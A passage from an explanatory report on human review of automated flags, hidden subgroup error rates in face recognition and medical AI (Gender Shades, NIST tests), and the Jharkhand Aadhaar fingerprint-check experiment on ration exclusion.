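Reviews also take time. At 20 minutes each, 144,500 files would occupy about 30 full-time caseworkers for a year. Kucharski makes this point in *Small hallucinations, big problems* about using a language model to search each day's news for an event with a one in 1,000 chance of appearing. With a 1% error rate, ten of every eleven alerts would be false. Checking one alert against its source is easy, but someone tracking many rare events would soon lose much of the time the model was supposed to save.

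### Why reviewers clear fewer wrong flags than they should

A reviewer who relies on the same record as the automated check may be misled by the same mistake. Suppose 60% of the agency's wrong flags come from faulty data that the reviewers also use, such as an employer's report of wages under the wrong person's name. If reviewers clear none of those and 80% of the rest, 67,660 wrong flags remain and precision rises only to 39%. Even careful, well-trained reviewers need a phone call or a payslip to find out that the record is wrong.

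Reviewers also miss errors that they can't catch just by comparing a figure with its source. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped figures but only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for what counted as valid, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. A wrongly applied eligibility rule may be just as hard for a caseworker to spot.

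Reviewers may also trust the machine over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested how doctors respond to false flags in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists each read 20 brain scans with and without AI software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), with at least four weeks between the two readings. Half of the scans contained at least one false AI finding. Without the software, the three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spots in 63% of their ratings. With it, they were certain in only 23%, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these findings instead of nine. The three most experienced readers were certain in 63% of their ratings both with and without the software.

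This result is encouraging for agencies that can afford experts, but it is based on three people and 30 ratings. A larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found that experience was only partly protective. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

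| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures may exaggerate what happens in practice, because a clinic would soon stop using a product that was wrong in 30% of cases, and the readers had no time to learn how unreliable it was. But a benefit check with 31% precision is wrong in 69% of the cases it flags.

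People defer to advice from other people as well as from machines. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice that humans had written, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice made the doctors significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. A junior colleague who marks files as doubtful might therefore influence the reviewer in much the same way as the software does.

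Some reviewers follow a flag they don't believe. Two radiologists in Kim's experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences. A caseworker can be in the same position. If she clears a flag and the claim turns out to be ineligible, she is accountable for the decision, but if she confirms a wrong flag, she can say she followed the system.

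The time and effort it takes to overrule an AI also matter. In Beck's experiment, participants who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. An agency that lets caseworkers confirm a flag with one click but requires a written justification to clear it gives them a similar reason to leave the flag in place. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though at £0.75 it may have been too small to have an effect.

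*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affected medical experts as they estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but the resulting errors were larger. The 7% looks low beside the mammogram results partly because its denominator includes all the assessments in which the advice was right and could not have misled anybody.

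### Evidence that reviewers resist

Other research finds less deference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks from their own jobs, while many of the other nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or knowledge. The survey suggests that some of the bias comes from participants who have no incentive to check properly. That lack of incentive can't explain the mammogram results, since the radiologists were doing familiar work, but it is a good reason not to apply figures from online workers directly to caseworkers.

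Reviewers who resist advice may still fail to remove its errors. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants. Some worked alone, some had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a model that favoured men and Germans. Participants followed both models only weakly, though most would have earned more by following them completely, a pattern the researchers call algorithm aversion. But they followed the discriminatory model just as readily as the fair one, despite being warned about it, and their choices shifted against women and Italians. In a hiring experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases,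 study finds* (2025), people copied a severely biased system's picks around 90% of the time. People deferred to different degrees in the two experiments, but human judgement did not filter out the bias in either.

The best results come when people have information that the software lacks. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that, in a child protection field experiment, randomised access to a risk algorithm reduced child injuries by 29%. Workers with access paid closer attention to information that complemented the algorithm's. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a risk score beside the usual case records. They changed their decisions mainly for the children at highest risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Both experiments measured what happened to children, which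 matters more than whether staff agreed with a score, but they do not show how many wrong scores staff corrected.

Training alone is a weak remedy. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who received error-free ones. Giving reviewers a second source of information may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT's help, and its advice on three of them contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was and a traffic-light rating of each answer, computed from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

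### When low precision is acceptable

Most fire alarms are false, according to Scientific American, but nobody wants to remove them, because a few minutes outside is a minor inconvenience compared with being caught in a real fire. Medical screening relies on similar reasoning. Doctors do not operate on the basis of a suspicious mammogram alone, but order further images and perhaps a biopsy. Many of the women they recall turn out to be healthy, and the follow-up tests can establish this before treatment begins. Kim's radiologists agreed that software should miss as few aneurysms as possible and leave the false findings for them to sort out.

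Even cheap flags can do harm. According to Scientific American, doctors don't screen everybody for rare diseases because of the harm from false positives. Some of Kim's readers feared that a false finding could lead to an invasive examination with complications. A screening programme is worthwhile only if the benefit from all its right flags exceeds the harm from all its wrong ones, including worry and extra tests.

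The same comparison applies to the agency, which makes 2.2 wrong flags for each right one. Stopping every flagged payment would therefore be very hard to defend when families depend on the money. If a flag leads only to a five-minute phone call, the 99,500 wrong flags take up about 8,300 hours of eligible people's time, which may be reasonable for finding 45,000 ineligible claims.

However, a flag must not put eligible people through anything more than the phone call. If the agency stops paying anybody who does not answer, and 10% of the eligible people it calls miss the call, 9,950 of them lose their payments though nobody has found fault with their claims. So payments must continue until a reviewer decides, and a missed call must not count as an admission of wrongdoing. The reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the record behind the flag, enough time to examine it, and the authority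 to clear the claim without risking their own position. A police officer deciding whether to act on a face match needs much the same. The flags must also be few enough for people to keep taking them seriously, and no group should receive so many that even a phone call becomes a burden.

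## Why do tests that report averages miss failures concentrated in small groups?

An agency can't tell from an overall error rate whether one group receives far more wrong flags than another. The overall rate is an average over everybody, so a small group has little effect on it, however often the system wrongly flags the group's members.

A subgroup is a part of the population that shares a feature which may affect the error rate, whether or not the law protects that feature. Women over 65 are a subgroup, and so are people with worn fingertips or two surnames. If the subgroups don't overlap and together include everybody, the average error rate is a weighted sum:

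average error rate = (*w*₁ × *e*₁) + (*w*₂ × *e*₂) + …

Each *w* is a subgroup's share of the population, and each *e* is that subgroup's error rate. Suppose 1% of people face an error rate of 20% and the rest face 0.5%. The average is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.5%, or about 0.70%. The vendor then releases an update that lowers the majority's rate to 0.3% and raises the small group's to 30%. The next table shows what happens in a population of 10 million.

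| | Error rate before | Errors before | Error rate after | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group (100,000 people) | 20% | 20,000 | 30% | 30,000 |
| Everyone else (9.9 million) | 0.5% | 49,500 | 0.3% | 29,700 |
| Whole population | 0.70% | 69,500 | 0.60% | 59,700 |

The average improves, although the system now fails 10,000 more people in the small group, and half of all its errors fall on 1% of the population. Someone might defend the update because it causes 9,800 fewer errors overall, but a tester who saw only the averages would not know that it had increased failures in the small group.

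No single term in the formula can exceed the whole sum, so a subgroup's error rate is at most the average divided by the subgroup's share of the population. With an average of 0.7%, a subgroup that makes up 10% of the population could have an error rate of up to 7%, and one that makes up 1% could have a rate of up to 70%. At the same average, the system could fail every member of a subgroup of 70,000 people in a population of 10 million.

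In a test, each group's weight in the average is its share of the people tested. The average before the update would be 0.5% if the sample contained nobody from the small group, and 10.25% if half the sample came from that group. A vendor can therefore improve its average by testing an easier mix of people, without changing the software.

### Why errors cluster

One reason a machine-learning model may fail more often on a small group is that it had too few training examples from that group. Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its total error over all the examples, so a group that supplies 1% of them has about as little influence on the model as on a test average. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results from the US standards institute's face recognition tests, lists under-representation in training data as a possible cause of false matches. The algorithm may then give higher similarity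 scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another.

Some sensors work better for some bodies than for others. Buolamwini and Gebru point out in *Gender Shades* (2018) that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. NIST adds that if nobody adjusts a camera for very tall or very short people, it photographs their faces at an angle, and the software fails to recognise them more often. Better lighting or an adjustable camera may help these people more than a new model would.

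Some people's records are less reliable than others', which affects fixed rules and data matching as well as machine learning. Suppose an agency compares the wages a claimant declares with the wages employers report, and each employer's report has a 1% chance of being wrong. The comparison wrongly flags 1% of honest people who had one job during the year, but 3.9% of those who had four. The agency needs more accurate reports or a rule that allows for common mistakes in them, since this rule has no training data to improve.

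Labels can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a public collection of X-rays of limbs and joints, each labelled normal or abnormal. The labels correctly marked 92% of fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. The researchers trained a model on these labels and measured its AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen abnormal image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative disease. The researchers thought this gap was unlikely to matter much to patients, since the disease is rarely an urgent finding. Degenerative disease was the most common of the three kinds of abnormality they counted, which shows that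 an average can also hide failures in a large group.

The last cause is using one threshold for everybody. If software tends to give higher similarity scores to photos of two different people when both are from one group, a shared threshold will produce more false matches in that group. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a face recognition system usually cannot change its threshold according to who is in the photo.

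### Gender Shades

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified people in photos as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of the two existing test sets they examined, so they built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers split in the middle into lighter and darker groups.

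| Share of people misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A disaggregated evaluation reports results for each subgroup as well as the average. The table shows that it can still hide a failure if it groups people by only one feature at a time. Microsoft's error rates for women and for darker-skinned people are each little more than half its rate for darker-skinned women. Across the three products, darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the test but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors.

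The average error rate depends heavily on the mix of faces in the test set. This one was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's error rates for these groups were 20.8%, 6.0%, 1.7% and 0.0% respectively, which average 6.3% when weighted by group size. An older test set, released by the US government in 2015, was 4.4% darker-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. With that mix, the same error rates would average 2.2%.

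To check whether worse photos from the African parliaments could explain the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African members alone, whose portraits were consistent in pose and lighting. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and no one else. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour alone was the cause, because darker skin might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

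Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from recognising who they are. Grother and colleagues complained that many people had cited results like these as evidence against face recognition, which the research had not tested. Their 2019 study set out to test face recognition itself.

### What NIST found in 2019

Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. In the good-quality application photos, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They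 were also more common among women, children and the elderly.

Two of the findings support training data and cameras as causes. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, reversing the usual pattern. The groups with the most false negatives also differed between types of photo. In mugshots, which police take with standardised equipment, false negatives were most common among Asian people and American Indians. In the lower-quality border photos, they were more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

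The study also found a flaw in most earlier academic research, which set a separate threshold for each group so that every group had the same false positive rate, then compared false negatives. This hid the largest differences between groups, which appear in the false positive rates when one threshold applies to everybody.

However, some developers supplied accurate search algorithms whose false positive rates showed no detectable difference between groups, so unequal errors were not inevitable. According to NIST's summary of the study, the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate.

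### What newer NIST results show

The best algorithms have improved a great deal since 2019, and some developers have reduced the differences between groups. In the talk *Face Recognition*, the study's lead author, Grother (2026), said that a search with a leading recent algorithm will find a person who is in the database 100% of the time if the stored photo is not too old and the image is unmanipulated and of adequate quality. He listed demographics among the remaining caveats. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that differences between groups are also shrinking in the newest software for estimating age from a face, a separate task.

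Some algorithms still wrongly match strangers far more often in some groups than in others. NIST gives the example of an Innovatrics algorithm, run at a single threshold for all groups, that should wrongly match about three pairs of strangers in 100,000. When both strangers were Polish men aged 20 to 35, it matched about one pair in 16,000. For Kenyan women aged 20 or under it matched one in 200, and for Nigerian women over 65 one in 72, roughly 220 times the rate for the Polish men. All the photos were good frontal portraits, so poor image quality cannot explain the difference.

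Even a low error rate per comparison can produce many false matches, because a search compares each face with everybody in the database. NIST illustrates this with a hypothetical database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software wrongly matches one pair of women in 100,000 and one pair of men in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database compares her with 20,000 other women, so roughly 20% of such searches return a false match. For men the figure is 0.8%. If police searched for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who were not in the database, they would get about 200 false matches for women and eight for men, even though women are only a fifth of the database.

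The make-up of the database complicates comparisons between groups. In NIST's tests, one search algorithm produced false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which would account for only a small part of the gap. Another algorithm, searching the same database, kept every group's rate within three times that of Eastern European women. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for whichever group has the most false positives. This protects that group, but a stricter threshold also causes more missed matches for everyone.

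Age also affects how often matches are missed. Grother showed results for a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm that searched for travellers in a database of 1.6 million people. When the stored photo showed someone in their early teens and the new one was taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60, and some other companies' algorithms did much better with teenagers.

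An international standard published in 2024 requires testers to summarise how unequal error rates are across groups. One of its measures divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, a kind of average suited to numbers that differ by large factors. But testers can calculate this measure only for groups that the records identify. NIST's search tables divide people by sex and region of birth because NIST has that information for the photos, and it uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity.

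### Groups that nobody recorded

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for data with important subgroups that nobody has labelled. Their most serious example is a model that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The model came from a reproduction of a well-known earlier study, and its AUC of 0.87 closely matched the published result. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

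The researchers labelled whether each pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in the test set had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The model seems to have learned to recognise drains as well as collapsed lungs. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so these largely determined the overall score. But patients with drains are already being treated, so the model performed worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill. Precision was 90% for cases with drains and 60% for those without, though part of that gap may be because cases with drains were four times as common.

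Comparing results by age, sex or race would not have tested for this failure directly. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes dividing test data by recorded categories as the standard approach in medicine, and notes that it misses problems caused by image features that nobody recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the features behind clinically important failures often don't match the information most readily available to developers.

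A study of mammography software shows why testers need both kinds of subgroup. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that the software was more likely to miss abnormalities in images with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue. This remained true after the researchers allowed for breast density, race and age. Race had no significant association with missed abnormalities. But *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (2026) cites research in which chest X-ray models consistently underdiagnosed patients from underserved groups, most often those who belonged to more than one such group.

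Software can help find unlabelled groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a clustering algorithm, which sorts similar cases together, on the pneumothorax images. Drains appeared in 84% of the cases in a cluster with few errors but only 17% of those in a cluster with many, a difference that could have led an auditor to the problem. The same method failed to separate the important groups in the bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* suggests one reason such searches can fail. They usually sort cases by the model's internal representation of each image, but models learn during training to ignore details such as scanner settings, so the representation may not contain the feature that causes the errors.

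### What a clean test result leaves open

Even when testers know which subgroup to examine, they may have too few of its members to estimate its error rate precisely. Suppose a system makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent tests. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above 0.3%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 0.3%. In a population of 10 million, errors could still affect as many as 30,000 people.

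Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, the highest plausible error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n*, and −ln(0.05) is very close to 3. The shortcut is less accurate for very small samples, so the next table uses the exact calculation for a subgroup of 100,000 people who make up 1% of the population.

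| Subgroup members tested without a failure | Highest plausible error rate | People in the subgroup who could be affected | Random sample needed to include that many members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 300,000 |

A random sample of 1,000 people would contain only about ten members of this subgroup. If the system failed 20% of the subgroup, there would be about an 11% chance that it failed none of those ten. Testers can avoid the very large random samples in the last column by recruiting more people from small groups.

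The rule also applies to published results. Microsoft's error rate of 0.0% for lighter-skinned men in *Gender Shades* came from about 385 people, so the true rate could have been as high as 0.8%. The South African comparison included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. No errors among them is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, still well below the 23.8% for darker-skinned women. Small samples also make error rates above zero uncertain. In another of Oakden-Rayner's experiments, a model found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but 90% of the 38 subtle ones. Missing about four of 38 is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 3% to 25%.

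When a tester examines many small groups, however, some will look bad by chance. If 1,000 people are divided into 100 groups of ten, and the true error rate in every group is 0.5%, about five groups will contain at least one failure and so appear to have an error rate of 10% or more. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, recommends choosing the subgroups before the test and reporting the uncertainty of each result. Choosing subgroups in advance would not have revealed the problem with chest drains, which the radiologist discovered by looking at mistakes. A tester who finds a group that way should check the result on new cases before relying on it.

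### Errors that never enter the count

Even a large test with well-chosen subgroups can miss failures among people who are left out of the data. Suppose 1,000 manual workers try to register with a fingerprint system, 80 fail, and the scanner later rejects 2% of the other 920. The published error rate would be 2%, because match error rates leave out people who could not enrol, but about 98 of the 1,000, nearly 10%, could not use the system. Test sets can leave people out in a similar way. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that most large collections of faces rely on face detection software to find the photos. Faces that the detector tends to miss are less likely to be in the collection, so tests that use it may not show how well other software handles them.

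Test conditions may also be easier than real use. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 competition in which the best algorithm for diagnosing skin lesions had a balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the different diagnoses) of 82.0% on a familiar kind of test data, but only 58.8% on data meant to reflect the variety seen in clinics. Diagnoses absent from the training data were especially difficult. Critics have similarly argued that NIST tests face recognition on unrealistically good images. NIST accepts that its images don't show every possible defect and that poor photos cause more missed matches. But it replies that large differences in false matches appear even with good photos, and that worse photos may increase or reduce those differences, depending on the algorithm.

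Another mistake is to count repeated samples from one person as independent tests. Suppose 50 people each press a fingerprint reader 20 times, and all 1,000 readings succeed. If failures are entirely random, the error rate is at most 0.3%, as before. If they are entirely persistent, the other 19 readings from each person add nothing, and the tester has only 50 independent results, which allow a rate of up to 5.8%. For cases in between, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent tests as

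*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the total number of readings, *m* is the number from each person and *r* is the correlation between one person's results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 readings are worth about 95 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 3%.

Repeated samples do more damage when images of the same person appear in both the training data and the test. The model can then score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart scans, reports that published models usually have accuracies above 95% when researchers split the images at random, but 60% to 90% when they put each patient's images in only one of the two sets. These figures come from studies of different tasks, so the overlap may not explain the whole gap. Some researchers cannot check for overlap between patients. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning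 (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* reports a model that made no mistakes on its internal test of brain scans. The researchers had removed identical files, but the data did not record which patient each image came from, and they advise particular caution about the perfect score.

Once a system is running, the operator often learns whether its decisions were correct in only some cases, and the system determines which ones. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose an agency has 10,000 ineligible claims from employees and another 10,000 from self-employed people, whose earnings leave fewer records, and it investigates only the claims that its check flags.

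| | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Ineligible claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 9,000 | 3,000 | 75% | 1,000 |
| Self-employed people | 3,000 | 1,000 | 75% | 7,000 |

The investigators would find the same precision for both groups and might conclude that the check works equally well for each. They would have no record of the figures in the last column. If the agency then trained a new model on the investigated cases, the model would learn that most ineligible claims come from employees.

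Other decisions hide wrongful denials. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so it can count its bad loans but not the applicants it wrongly refused. A benefits agency that wrongly stops a payment may find out only if the claimant appeals, so its figures will miss the people least able to appeal.

An agency can look for missed cases by investigating a random sample of those the system did not flag, but this takes a lot of work when the cases it is looking for are rare. The national agency with 10 million claims missed 5,000 ineligible ones among the 9.86 million it did not flag. If its staff investigated 1,000 of those 9.86 million at random, they would find an average of 0.5 missed cases, far too few to compare groups.

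### Equal error rates or equal precision

A tester with good data for every subgroup still has to decide which measure should be equal, because an imperfect system usually can't equalise all of them. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed this in 2016, and it follows from the earlier formula for right flags per wrong flag. If two groups have the same sensitivity and false positive rate but different base rates, their precision must differ unless the system produces no false positives or catches nothing. The national agency's check, which wrongly flags 1% of eligible claims, would have a precision of 83% in a region where 5% of claims are ineligible, but only 31% in a second region where 0.5% are. To raise the second region's precision to 83% without catching fewer ineligible claims, the agency would have to cut the false positive rate there to about 0.1%. Eligible people in the first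 region would then be ten times as likely to be wrongly flagged. A tester should therefore report both error rates, the precision and the base rate for each group, and choose which gap matters most according to the harm each error does. If a wrong flag can stop someone's food money, that is usually the gap in false positive rates. The base rates should come from random checks, because a group that investigators examine more often will appear to contain more ineligible claims.

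## What happened when biometric systems were used on whole populations?

India's Aadhaar is the largest biometric identity system in the world. The government launched it in 2009 to give every resident a number linked to biometric records such as fingerprints, and had issued 1.24 billion numbers by June 2019. One of its main uses is in the Public Distribution System, which sells each member of an eligible household 5 kg of grain a month, at 80–90% below the market price, through about 527,000 ration shops. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) measured what happened when the state of Jharkhand made people verify their identity with a fingerprint before collecting their grain.

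The state had good reason to check who collected subsidised grain, because shop dealers could record grain as distributed and sell it on the open market for several times the subsidised price. By one estimate, 42% of the grain was diverted this way nationally in 2011–12. Anyone named on a household's paper ration card could collect its grain, and dealers recorded sales in a ledger that officials rarely audited.

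### The check at the ration shop

From August 2016, dealers in Jharkhand typed each household's card number into an electronic device, which listed the members whose Aadhaar numbers were linked to the card. The dealer selected the person who had come to the shop, and the device compared that person's fingerprint with the central Aadhaar database. After three failed attempts, the person could ask for a one-time password by text message. This was little help to people without a phone, and rural Jharkhand had only 40 phone connections per 100 people, the fewest of India's 19 major states. The dealer could not manually override the device.

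About 81% of the shops worked like this. Another 15% had no internet connection, so their devices stored fingerprints without checking them. The remaining 4% checked prints only when they could get a signal.

A household could be turned away because a fingerprint did not match, which is a false negative in verification. It could also be turned away because nobody had linked an Aadhaar number to its ration card. The device then had no names to list, so nobody in the household could try a fingerprint scan. Better fingerprint software would not fix this gap in the database.

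Any failure rate for such a system therefore needs a clear denominator. Suppose 100 people come to a shop. Ninety succeed on the first press, and ten have worn fingertips and fail all three times. Of the 120 presses, 30 fail, so the failure rate is 25% for presses but only 10% for people. If each press instead had an independent 25% chance of failing, fewer than 2% of people would fail three times in a row. A reported failure rate of 25% could describe either case. Neither the rate for presses nor the rate for people would include households with no linked card, because they never reach the scanner.

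### The Jharkhand experiment

To measure the whole effect, Muralidharan and colleagues surveyed households instead of relying on the devices' records. They persuaded the state to introduce the devices in a random order across 132 sub-districts, each with about 96,000 people. Eighty-seven sub-districts received them early, and the other 45 served as a control group until the following spring. The researchers interviewed 3,840 beneficiaries, chosen to represent 15.1 million people in 17 of the state's 24 districts. They then compared what the beneficiaries had received with what the government had sent to the shops.

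The state followed the plan closely. When the researchers returned, 91% of households in the early areas said their shop was using the device, compared with 6% in the control areas.

On average, the fingerprint checks did not reduce government spending, and they hardly changed the value of the food people received or the share that went missing. Households spent 17% more in time and money to collect their rations, partly because they made twice as many wasted trips. The researchers found no sign that problems were worst where phone signals were weak, though critics had expected this.

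Some people lost out, which the average did not show. The share of beneficiaries who received nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points. The researchers estimate that nearly 300,000 people lost their rations as a result, somewhat fewer than the roughly 360,000 that 2.4% of 15.1 million would give.

Most of these people belonged to the 23% of households that still had no Aadhaar number linked to their cards a few months before the devices arrived. Among them, the chance of receiving no rice or wheat rose by 10 percentage points, a 50% increase. This added about 2.3 points to the rate for all households, which is nearly all of the overall increase. These households also tended to be poorer and less educated than the rest, and so less able to buy food at the market price.

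The overall estimate is not very precise. Its p-value is below 0.1, so if the checks had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large less than one time in ten. Researchers usually look for less than one in twenty. The result is more believable than the p-value suggests, because the losses appeared where one would expect them, among households that had no linked card and so could not pass the check.

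The old system also failed many people. In the control areas, about 15% of beneficiaries received nothing in any given month. At most 3% of these were "ghosts", fictitious people on the lists, and most of the others were real people who said they had been unable to collect. Fingerprint checks made this problem worse for one group and, by themselves, saved the government no money.

The exclusion happened even though officials worked hard to prevent it. They waited to launch until more than 75% of cards had a linked number, and six months later the figure in the early areas was 95%. But in a programme of this size, a 75% target leaves millions of people unlinked on the first day, and each of them would be refused every month until somebody fixed the cause.

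### When the state began to subtract the missing grain

The government defended the fingerprint checks as only a first step. Once it knew how much grain each shop had handed out, it could stop sending grain that the shop should still have in stock. It began this reconciliation in all areas at once in July 2017. Reconciliation is a fixed accounting rule that doesn't depend on how well the scanner reads a finger, so its effects should not be added to the biometric check's error rate.

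Suppose a shop's customers are entitled to 100 kg of rice a month, and its device records that they collect 80 kg. The government had been sending 100 kg regardless, so the records show 20 kg left over each month. After two months with the device, the shop should have 40 kg in stock, and the government would now send it only 60 kg. After eleven months, it should have 220 kg and would receive nothing for two months. If the dealer had already sold the surplus, or it had rotted, customers would find too little rice.

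In areas that had used the devices for only two months, the value of the food the government sent out fell by 19%. Beneficiaries bore 22% of that reduction, so they lost about 4% of the food's value. In areas with eleven months of records, the value fell by 37% and beneficiaries bore 34% of the reduction, a loss of about 13%. In the first month alone, an additional 1.7 million people received nothing. Dealers and beneficiaries objected, and the state suspended the policy after four months but brought it back the following year.

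Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that reconciliation excluded between 1.2 and 1.7 million people at some point, compared with about 300,000 for the fingerprint checks. The evidence for the reconciliation estimate is somewhat weaker, because the state did not introduce reconciliation at random. The researchers compared food supplies before and after July 2017. To check whether something else had changed at the same time, they also looked at sugar, salt and kerosene, which the rule did not cover.

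Reconciliation reduced theft, but only about half of the fall in supplies over its four months came out of what dealers had been diverting. The other half came out of people's rations. The researchers calculate that if the state had forgiven the old shortfalls and counted only from July, it could have eliminated 77% of the diversion without reducing what people received. They based this prediction on differences between the newer and older areas, and nobody has tried the approach in Jharkhand.

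Dealers also cheated customers despite the fingerprint checks. Some people confirmed with a fingerprint that they had received more grain than the dealer gave them. The device had identified them correctly, so these transactions counted as successful in every measure of biometric accuracy.

### Andhra Pradesh's slower rollout

The same researchers had earlier found much better results from a similar technology in the state of Andhra Pradesh, which used biometric smartcards to pay people in rural welfare programmes. Andhra Pradesh introduced the cards over several years, whereas Jharkhand installed its devices in under six months. It also gave staff ample room to override the check by hand when a fingerprint failed. Less money went missing, and the researchers found no harm to beneficiaries.

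A dishonest official could abuse an override by claiming that a fingerprint had failed and keeping the money. Even with overrides, theft in Andhra Pradesh fell enough to make the programme worthwhile. A state could limit the abuse by recording every override and investigating the offices that use them most.

The comparison can't establish how much of the difference came from the overrides, because the two states differ in more than their rules, one programme paid money while the other sold food, and Andhra Pradesh's slower pace gave people more time to enrol. But the override most directly addresses what went wrong in Jharkhand. Letting dealers serve familiar customers with unlinked cards, and note the reason, would have prevented the kind of exclusion the experiment found, whatever the scanner's error rate.

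### Searching 19 million faces

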